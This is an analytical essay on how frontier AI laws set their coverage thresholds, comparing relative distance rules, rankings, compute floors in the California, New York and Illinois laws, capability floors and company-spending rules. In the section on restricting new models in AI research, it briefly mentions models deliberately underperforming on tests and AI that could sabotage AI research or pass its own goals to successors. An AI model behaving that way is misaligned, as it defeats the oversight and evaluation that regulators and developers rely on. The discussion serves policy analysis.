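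An AI developer would probably lose less by holding back an improvement than a television maker did. Amano and Ohashi estimate that households would pay $157 to $260 more for a set that was 10 percentage points more efficient, though part of that premium may be for the sets' other features. A maker that delayed such a set gave up those sales. Few customers would pay more for a better test of whether an AI model can help build a weapon, and most would never know the test existed. A developer could use the test without disclosing it until regulators had settled what counts as state of the art. It would lose some reputation for safety research, but little revenue.

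A company's incentive to push requirements up depends on how much more they would cost its rivals. For the leading closed developers, many safeguards probably cost about the same, and they can copy methods that one of them publishes, which weakens the incentive. A company that attracts customers by being safer might even lose from a rule that made its rivals match it. The makers of efficient televisions lost in this way.

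The burden of compliance differs much more between closed and open-weight developers. Suppose a rule required every developer to block dangerous requests as well as the best one does. A closed developer can run a filter on its own servers. An open-weight developer can't make people run a filter on their own machines, and anyone can remove safeguards trained into the model. To comply, the open-weight developer might have to stop publishing weights. Closed developers therefore have a clear commercial interest in such a rule, even if it is also justified on safety grounds.

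Amodei's call for mandatory reviews of both closed and open models fits this interest. The voluntary review already covers Anthropic, so a mandatory one would add little to its costs and more to those of its open-weight competitors. But it would address Anthropic's stated worry that careless rivals set the pace, so the call is weak evidence of his motives. Support for a rule that cost Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence of concern for safety. There is no documented case of an AI developer improving a safeguard in order to raise the standard for others.

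Regulators could guard against the Unocal problem by asking developers to disclose any patents or exclusive data before a method becomes the standard. Averaging over several developers, as the Clean Air Act does with the best-performing 12% of factories, would help less in AI because there are so few leading developers that 12% of them might be a single company.

When a leader improves its safeguards, only the rivals that the rule covers have to match them. Under the distance rule in the five-developer example, B has to match A's safeguards only until A releases the model that scores 110. After that, the stricter requirement applies only to A. To use its safeguards against B, A would have to keep its lead small enough for the rule to still cover B.

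## A proposed rule for models near the largest training run

When Heim and Koessler wrote in May 2024, the US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was higher than the training compute of any existing model. Nine months later xAI released Grok-3, which took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kumar and Manning describe a "frontier-connected" threshold, which would rise with the training compute of the leading models.

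At the start of a three-month period, the regulator would note the largest training run to date. A model trained in those three months would bring extra reporting or transparency duties if it used more compute than that run, or if it came within a set distance below it. This is a distance rule measured in compute. If $R$ is the largest run and $d$ is the distance in orders of magnitude, the coverage line is

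$$L = \frac{R}{10^{d}}.$$

Kumar and Manning consider distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which put the threshold at about a third, a tenth and a thirtieth of $R$. They use the rule to count models and don't develop it into legislation.

### How many models each rule would catch

Kumar and Manning first project the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume 40% of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest get roughly 90% of the compute, the next factor of ten gets 9%, and so on. The largest run alone takes between 5% and 50%. Finally, they draw models at random from each size group until the group's compute runs out, and repeat the forecast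 1,000 times.

The table gives the median number of new models each year. The figures for the two fixed floors are approximate because they are differences between the forecast's year-end totals.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

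By the end of 2028, the totals reach 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). The relative rule covers twice as many models as the 10²⁶ floor in 2025 and fewer than half as many in 2028. It would cover 6 to 8 models a year with a distance of 0.5, and 20 to 24 with a distance of 1.5.

The steady count comes largely from the method. Suppose the year's training compute is $T$ and the largest run takes a share $s$ of it. The models within a factor of ten of the largest get $0.9T$ between them, and a typical one is about 0.32 times the size of the largest, so their number is

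$$N \approx \frac{0.9\,T}{0.32\,sT} \approx \frac{2.8}{s}.$$

$T$ cancels out, so growth in computing doesn't change the number of models near the frontier. If the largest run takes half the compute, there is room for about 6 models near it, and if it takes 5%, there is room for 56. The forecast stays level because it assumes no further trend in $s$ after 2025, but $s$ fell from 46% in 2020 to 15% in 2022. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest rose from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and fell to 11 in 2023. The 90% interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35, so an office that hired staff for fifteen models could end up with more than twice that many models.

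Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its intervals. They had also used those years to build the forecast, so this supports the method less than a test on new data would. Under their alternative assumptions, the median forecast for the total number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP ranges from 137 to 359.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 80 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2028 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning expect slower growth, with 47 models by the start of 2028. Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so DeepSeek-R1 and the DeepSeek-V3 model it was built on count as one. A law that treated every variant as a separate model would cover more models.

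Epoch AI is also less sure that the number of models near the frontier will stay steady. Its middle scenario has 11 models in 2030 that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The low scenario has 3, because only one or two developers keep investing at that scale, and the high scenario has 56. The same scenarios put between 61 and 528 models above 10²⁶ FLOP. A relative rule would probably catch far fewer models in 2030 than a 10²⁶ floor, but its workload is proportionally harder to predict.

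Actual counts have so far been consistent with the forecasts. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, identifies 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of that year was 45. But Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, because many developers don't disclose their compute. When Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A bad estimate misclassifies only one model under a fixed floor, but under a frontier-connected rule, a bad estimate for the largest run changes the threshold for every developer.

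### A very large run and an efficient copy

Three real models show how the rule would have worked. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and DeepSeek released the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. The table uses compute estimates and capability scores from Epoch AI and treats Grok 4's training run as the largest.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | $d = 0.5$ | $d = 1$ | $d = 1.5$ |
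|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 150 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The narrowest version would have exempted GPT-5, then the world's most capable model, because xAI had used nearly eight times as much compute to train Grok 4, a weaker model. With a distance of 1, the line is at 5.0 × 10²⁵ and GPT-5 is above it by a third. Epoch calls both compute estimates speculative, and only xAI knows for certain how much compute Grok 4 took. If it was actually 7 × 10²⁶, the line would be at 7 × 10²⁵ and this version would exempt GPT-5 too, so OpenAI's duties would depend on xAI's figure.

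No developer would pay for a giant training run just to free others from the rule. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, the 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP needed to free GPT-5 would cost around $460 million, far more than the $30 million a year that B spends on compliance in the five-developer example. But developers enlarge their runs for their own reasons, so they are still likely to free others as a side effect.

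DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5's score eight months later with about a seventh of the compute. Epoch's figures can't show how much of that came from distillation and how much from better methods, but the rule misses the model either way. Widening the distance is a poor remedy, because the line would have to be set at less than a fiftieth of the largest run's compute to reach DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it would then also catch many models that used similar compute far less effectively. The model also falls 3% below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, but the European Commission can still designate a model for its capabilities, and a rule based on compute alone needs a similar power.

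### Ranking models or ranking companies

A ranking rule fixes the number of models or developers it covers, so the workload it creates is easier to predict. Researchers already use such rankings. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute when they were released. An earlier version used the top 5. The same change in a law would double the number of places on the list.

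The rule's effect also depends on what it ranks. In the five-developer example, developers A to E have models that score 100, 97, 94, 88 and 80. A ranking of developers uses each developer's best model. Each row after the first starts from the original scores.

| What happens | Top three models | Top three developers | Top two developers | Floor at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B | A, B, C |
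| A releases models at 110, 108 and 106 | A | A, B, C | A, B | A, B, C |
| D and E copy their way up to 95 and 92 | A, B, D | A, B, D | A, B | A, B, C, D, E |
| A and B merge | A+B, C | A+B, C, D | A+B, C | A+B, C |

If A releases three versions of its new model, they fill all three places in a ranking of models, and B and C lose their duties. This helps A's rivals and gives A duties for two extra models, but A might still do it because customers want different prices and speeds. In the scores Epoch AI published in the summer of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a rule for the top nine models would have covered only those two companies.

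Ranking developers avoids this problem but makes coverage depend on company ownership. If A and B merge, D moves up to third place, so a top-three rule starts to cover it even though its model is no stronger than before.

Neither kind of ranking deals with copying. Suppose D and E distil the leaders' models and rise from 88 and 80 to 95 and 92. All five developers now have models above 90, but a top-two rule still covers only A and B. If 90 is the score at which a model can help someone build a weapon, the rule misses three dangerous models. D and E avoid the duties as long as they stay behind two other companies, whatever their scores. The distance rule does slightly better because it now covers D, which is within 5 points of A. A top-three rule also covers D, but it no longer covers C, whose model hasn't changed.

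### How often coverage would change

Going by Epoch AI's record of the most capable models, a rule for the single best model would have moved to a new model 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026. Those 17 models kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before the first of them, Claude 3 Opus, overtook it.

From GPT-5's release in August 2025 to June 2026, the leading model changed six times but the leading company only twice. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and lost it to OpenAI 23 days later. In the other changes, OpenAI replaced its own models. The next table ranks companies in two ways using the same scores and lists each release that changed either ranking.

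| Date | Release | Top two companies | Top three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (starting point) | OpenAI, xAI | OpenAI, xAI, Google |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, xAI | OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google, OpenAI | Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Google, OpenAI | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

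A top-three rule would have covered Anthropic on 29 September, stopped covering it on 18 November and covered it again six days later. The same three companies would then have stayed on the list until at least June. So a ranking of companies can be stable for months, but when scores are close it can change faster than a company could set up a testing programme.

Some of these changes of leader may not be real. On 29 September Anthropic passed Google by 0.7 points, but the uncertainty interval around each score is about 8 points wide. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also revises past scores as it adds benchmarks, so a regulator using the scores available then might have produced a different list.

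Which developer a rule covers can also depend on the test. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra first on its general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. (Another edition of the index gives Astra 167.) On the software engineering index, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A rule for the single leader would have covered OpenAI under the general index and Anthropic under the software engineering index. A top-two rule would have covered both companies under either index, though the choice of index could still affect which model ranks second and which ranks third.

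### Slowing the line down

Kumar and Manning's version already contains one remedy. It fixes the reference for three months, so a rival's release during that time doesn't change it until the next period begins. But Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs last about 100 days, which is longer than three months. A developer starting a run therefore can't know which reference will apply when it finishes, unless the law uses the one in force at the start.

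A fixed reset date also gives developers a reason to delay. Suppose, as in the example of the US review, that B's new model earns about $1.1 million a day more than its old one, and that the duties before release cost $30 million. If B knows that a rival's giant run will lift the line above its model at the next reset, it gains by waiting as long as the reset is no more than 27 days away. Because the rule covers models trained during the period, B would have to leave some training until after the reset, but a short final stage would be enough. Averaging the reference over several quarters, as regulators have proposed for bank size, would make the line rise more gradually.

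Another remedy is to keep a model covered once the rule has applied to it. B would then keep its duties when A's score jumped to 110, but it would also have more reason to wait. In the original example, holding its model back for a month until A moved the line cost B $10 million and saved it only $2.5 million in running costs. If the duties last as long as the model is on sale, and B expects to sell it for two years, releasing it now costs $60 million in compliance, all of which B could avoid by waiting a month at a cost of $10 million.

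Lasting coverage would also add to the regulator's work. Kumar and Manning's medians for a distance of 1 add up to 60 models between 2025 and the end of 2028. If developers kept them on sale, the regulator would be supervising all 60, compared with 81 under a 10²⁶ floor. The rule would lose most of its advantage in workload, and it would still not cover C's new model, even though that model was as capable as B's older one.

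Setting the threshold at last year's frontier, roughly as the Frontier Model Forum does, deals with more of the problem. In September 2026 the threshold would have been 150 on Epoch's index, which was GPT-5's score. By June 2026 at least seven developers had a model at that level, including the Chinese open-weight developers Moonshot and Z.ai. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points since January 2026. A rule that covered only models within 5 points of today's leader would usually miss them. The frontier advances about 14 points in a year, so a threshold set at last year's frontier would usually cover them.

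With last year's reference, a new release can't free a close rival from the duties until a year later, and B would lose far more by holding back for a year than it would save. Developers further behind could still gain by waiting, because they know a year ahead how the line will move. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153.4 would have become the reference on 18 November 2026. A company about to release a model scoring 153 in early November could have waited two weeks and avoided the duties.

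The best relative design seems to be a line set by last year's frontier and applied to every developer above it. It covers most fast followers, a company's new release doesn't change its rivals' duties the same day, and nobody has to decide which company is in third place. But it still stops covering a dangerous ability after about a year. A fixed floor, such as those in US state laws, avoids this as long as it measures the right thing.

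### Restricting new models in AI research

Under one of the AI Futures Project's tentative proposals from August 2026, developers could use AI to conduct or assist AI research only if the AI had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train and sell newer models. The aim is to slow the feedback loop in which AI systems help build their successors, and to delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or pass its own goals on to the next model.

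A developer's duties under the rule depend on dates, so a rival's release doesn't change them. A developer can't avoid the rule by staying behind the leader, and it gains nothing from making a model deliberately underperform on tests, a risk the AI Futures Project raises for rules based on measured capability. The rule could also reverse the usual order of deployment, since the public would get a model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research.

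If we use release dates to approximate when training ended, OpenAI's researchers could have used GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 155, under the rule in late September 2026, while customers were using GPT-6 Astra, which scores 166. The rule would probably narrow OpenAI's lead over its American rivals, because those rivals could use the same old model and OpenAI's newest models would no longer speed up its research.

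Foreign followers are a harder problem. Open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months overall, and by six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Both gaps are shorter than nine months, so a Chinese developer could do its research with a better model than an American leader was allowed to use. The Chinese developer wouldn't immediately pull ahead, because research also depends on chips and ideas, and it would have fewer new American models to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, but that estimate is for a complete halt, which this rule doesn't impose.

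Age is also an imprecise measure of danger. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model that OpenAI released in March 2026, scores 147. The rule would have put it off limits in late September while allowing the stronger GPT-5.2 Pro. The AI Futures Project mentions an alternative, a ban on using models above a fixed capability level to do AI research. It thinks the United States could adopt this ban on its own only if the level were fairly high, presumably because foreign developers would eventually pass a low one and keep going.

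To enforce the rule, auditors would have to check dates and also judge whether a model's work counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but it would drop those exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. The rule would also need to define when training ends. If a minor update restarted the nine-month period, researchers would have to work with models that nobody had corrected for at least nine months. If it didn't, a developer could keep improving an old model while continuing to use it.

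## Fixed floors in US state laws and New York's dropped distillation clause

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all use the same fixed floor, set in training compute, so a developer's duties do not depend on what its rivals release. A developer above the floor keeps its duties even if it trails the leader. But copying a leader's model takes much less training compute, so a developer that does this may stay below the floor.

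California's SB 53 came first and has applied since 1 January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer of such a model must publish a short report with each release, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Only these developers must also write and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

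New York's governor signed a different law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, which copies California's definitions almost word for word. Illinois followed with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same two thresholds for that law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, uses the same definition, according to Maldonado. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, but they stay in force until Congress or a court acts.

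Under the revenue test, a follower can avoid the duties of a large developer even if its model exceeds the compute floor. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and gives it away may earn far less than $500 million. Its short report would cover facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but the company would not have to test whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would become a large developer only in January 2028.

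California and New York do close one gap that company policies leave open. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". B therefore can't dismiss a danger in its model by pointing out that C's model gives the same instructions, though it might have been able to under Meta's framework.

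### Reviews that could raise the floor

California's legislature wanted the 10²⁶ floor to change over time. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The law directs it to define these terms so that they apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and to companies at the frontier.

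Updating the floor can make a developer's duties depend on its rivals' models again. Suppose the largest training run reaches 10²⁷ FLOP and the department recommends a floor of 3 × 10²⁶. If the legislature agrees, a developer whose model took 2 × 10²⁶ loses its duties because others trained larger models. The change would be slow and public, and no developer could count on it when timing a release. But if it happened every year, it would turn the fixed floor into a relative trigger that moves in steps.

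In its findings, the legislature lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as a purpose of the law, but it also warns that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and could need further legislation. The department's instructions follow the first finding and provide no way to act on the second.

New York left both findings out of its amended law. The law (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a yearly report, starting in 2028, with any recommended updates, but it does not direct officials to keep the definition at the frontier. New York's floor is therefore more likely to stay where it is, unless the state keeps copying California.

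### New York's clause on distilled models

The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), tried to address copying directly by counting some distilled models as frontier models. A model qualified if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or made it by distilling such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The compute cost included only the final training run, priced at average US cloud rates when training began.

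CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, suggests that lawmakers probably added the clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that reportedly cost only $6 million. Yet the clause would almost certainly not have covered a company like DeepSeek, because the duties applied only to a "large developer", one that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models.

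If D and E from the five-developer example distilled a leader's model with 2 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, D would spend $14 million and E $5.6 million, at Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP. Both models would pass the $5 million test and count as frontier models. But D would have to make eight such models, and E eighteen, before either became a large developer with any duties. The clause would mostly have covered leaders that distilled their own large models into cheaper ones.

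The definition of distillation had other gaps. The stronger model had to qualify under the first test, so a model distilled from GPT-5 would not have counted if GPT-5 was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates. The distilled model also had to be smaller than the original, which is hard to establish when a closed developer doesn't disclose its model's size. The distilled model's developer had to use a "supervised learning technique", which might have excluded a developer that used the stronger model only to grade its own model's answers during reinforcement learning. Someone would also have had to prove the distillation. CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, but DeepSeek has denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI.

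The March amendments removed the clause. The findings in the amended law do not mention distillation, so the legislature's reasons are uncertain. CSIS thinks lawmakers probably realised the clause would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. That objection is sound, but it supports covering such models however developers make them, and the amended law covers them only if their training passes 10²⁶ operations. The simpler explanation is that New York wanted to match California. The same amendments dropped the yearly independent audit, the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and special protection for whistleblowers.

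When New York removed the cost conditions, it also gave up a floor that would have risen automatically as the price of computing fell. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the same sum would buy about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028. No single developer controls that price, just as no single bank controls the economic growth to which the Federal Reserve wants to index its coefficients. The rising floor would have kept the number of covered models down, but it would also have exempted more followers.

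### Which developers the state laws reach

The table applies the shared floor to three models, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and capability scores.

| Model | Capability score | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? | Developer's revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 147 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 150 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | No | Unknown |

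The floor covers the weakest of the three models and misses the other two. DeepSeek could use ten times as much compute as it did for V4-Pro and stay below the floor. DeepSeek-R1 was further below it, because the model it was built on took only about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Reliable revenue figures for DeepSeek are missing, but they would not change the result, since revenue matters only after a developer passes the compute floor. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, both the compute and revenue figures are missing, so its status is unknown.

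An input floor can also miss a leading model such as GPT-5. OpenAI is a large frontier developer because of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, but the duties apply only to its frontier models. If Epoch's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5 fell below the floor, so SB 53 would not have required a risk summary for it even if the law had been in force at the time.

CSIS reports that Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). This is probably an undercount, because it includes nothing from Google or Anthropic and developers rarely disclose their compute. New York will soon provide better evidence of which companies consider themselves covered, because large frontier developers must file a statement with the state's financial regulator, which must publish a list of those that do.

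A follower that builds on another company's open-weight model also seems to escape the California and New York rules, which define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. A company that starts with a published model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and adds 10²⁵ of its own probably doesn't qualify, although Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check.

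Developers near the line can also argue about what counts as training. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether the compute total should include generating synthetic training data, or runs that failed and had to restart. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate the data. Its model is above the floor only if the compute used to generate the data counts. The California and New York definitions don't settle the question, and the states could answer it differently.

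For now, developers have little reason to avoid the threshold in these ways, because the duties are light. Most leading developers already publish safety frameworks. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Compliance costs little compared with the profit from a better model, so the earlier condition for holding back is not met. Illinois's audits will raise that cost somewhat. No evidence has emerged of a developer limiting a training run to stay below 10²⁶.

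### A floor on what models can do

Copying a model lets a developer stay below a floor on inputs because it replaces the input that the floor measures. It doesn't help in the same way with a floor on capability, which measures the copied ability itself. The next table shows the five developers after D and E have reached 95 and 92 by copying. The compute and research budgets are invented.

| Developer | Score | Training compute (FLOP) | Yearly AI research budget | Compute floor at 10²⁶ | Capability floor at 90 | Company budget above $1 billion |
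|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B | 97 | 3 × 10²⁶ | $5 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| C | 94 | 8 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| D | 95 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $400 million | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| E | 92 | 8 × 10²⁴ | $100 million | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

If a model that scores 90 can help someone build a weapon, only the capability floor covers all five dangerous models. It would still cover D and E if A's score rose to 110, or if ten other companies overtook them.

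However, the number of developers covered grows quickly. A floor at 150 on Epoch's index would have covered one developer when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and at least seven by the following June. The compute floor has a similar problem, as forecasts put over 200 models above 10²⁶ by 2030. But a capability floor also covers small companies with little money for compliance. That burden is justified if the capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, but if it was risky only while it was new, the regulator should raise the floor or drop the duties that existing tests have made unnecessary.

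Measurement is a harder problem. Reasoning models often do better when they have more time, so the same model might score 88 with one minute per question and 92 with ten. It might do better still if many copies divided up the work. A regulator would have to fix these conditions in advance, and a user with more computing power could exceed them.

SB 53 lists qualities that the Department of Technology should look for in a definition. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A test based on compute meets the first two criteria well, but outsiders mostly have to guess how much compute a developer used. A test based on capability does badly on the first two because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until its training ends. Outsiders can verify capability by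 testing the released model, though, and anyone can do that if the weights are open.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if a dangerous ability triggers the duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. C might skip the biology tests, never learn that its model can help make a pathogen, and truthfully report that it knows of no such ability. That would be a serious loss, because the public currently depends on large developers for much of its information about these risks. The remedy is to require every developer above a low threshold to run the tests, and to make only the further duties depend on the results. Training compute could set that threshold, as Heim and Koessler propose. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered both DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

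A capability floor also gives developers just above it a reason to hold back, but that reason weakens as they improve. Suppose each point of capability earns E $5 million a year and compliance costs $30 million. E could sell a model at 92, but it releases a version at 89 instead, giving up $15 million to save $30 million. A year later E could reach 97. Staying at 89 would now cost $40 million, so E releases the full model and complies. Under a distance rule, if the leader improved just as fast, the threshold would rise with E's capability and holding back would cost E only $15 million every year.

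### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurement problems by regulating companies. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. The rule still sets a fixed floor, but it applies to the company's spending.

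An entity rule works well for a leading developer's own small models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, could beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. An entity rule could extend OpenAI's duties to o1-mini, GPT-5 and models it never sells. It could also cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as weak protection of a secret training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

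A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, for example in banking and labour law. So few companies work at the frontier that a split would be easy to spot. That seems right for American companies, though a foreign developer's accounts may be much harder to check.

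The entity rule handles copying no better than the compute floor does. In the table it covers C, which the compute floor misses, but not D or E. A follower that distils a leader's model saves on research as well as on computing, so the more it copies, the further it stays below the rule's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that entity-based regulation might be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and that they "do not have any very good answer" for the remaining risk. They suggest stronger defences for critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on who may own powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

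An entity rule could still make copying harder by requiring large developers to look for networks of fraudulent accounts like those Anthropic described in February, and to share what they find. This would slow followers that depend on the leading models' answers, but would not affect a follower with good methods of its own.

Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has not passed, combines a test of company spending with a much lower cost threshold for individual models. As CSIS describes it, the bill covers models that cost more than $5 million in compute, distilled or not, if the developer's models cost more than $100 million in total over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the yearly total could include the many experiments behind a cheap final run like R1's. That would cover a well-funded follower that the original RAISE Act would have missed. In the example, D would be covered if more than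 a quarter of its $400 million budget went on compute that counts towards the total, but E would not be, because its entire budget is only $100 million.

### Adding followers once they catch up

A law could instead cover only the largest developers at first and extend its duties to others when there is evidence that this is needed. The trigger might be a smaller developer's model reaching a set level of capability, the release of a strong open-weight model, or a documented case of serious misuse.

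California considered a weak version of this. An earlier draft of SB 53, quoted by CSIS, would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if developers "significantly behind the frontier" might create substantial catastrophic risk. The attorney general could have proposed a remedy, but covering those developers would have required new legislation. CSIS compares this to the European Commission's power to designate a model below its compute threshold, but legislation is much slower. New York's legislature passed the first RAISE Act in June 2025, and the amended version takes effect about a year and a half later. Open-weight models have recently taken about four months to match the frontier, so a follower could copy several generations of models while the legislature was still debating the first.

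The draft clause would at least have addressed an objection Governor Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He warned that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The final SB 53 keeps that focus and replaces the attorney general's duty with the yearly review of definitions.

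A power to designate individual developers would work better if the law set the capability level in advance. Officials would then decide only whether D's model had reached 90, not how close D was to the leader. D would know what to expect, and a new release by A could not remove D from the law's coverage. The regulator also would not have to fully supervise every small developer whose model scores 60.

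Officials have to run the screening test on an open-weight model before its developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. If officials test E's model too late, they can impose duties on E only for its next model.

Any of these designs would still be hard to enforce against foreign followers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three laws, as written, apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. But a Chinese developer with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore a fine from Illinois. The states would have more influence over American companies that host the developer's model or build products on it, and could require them to check whether the model had passed the screening test before offering it to customers.
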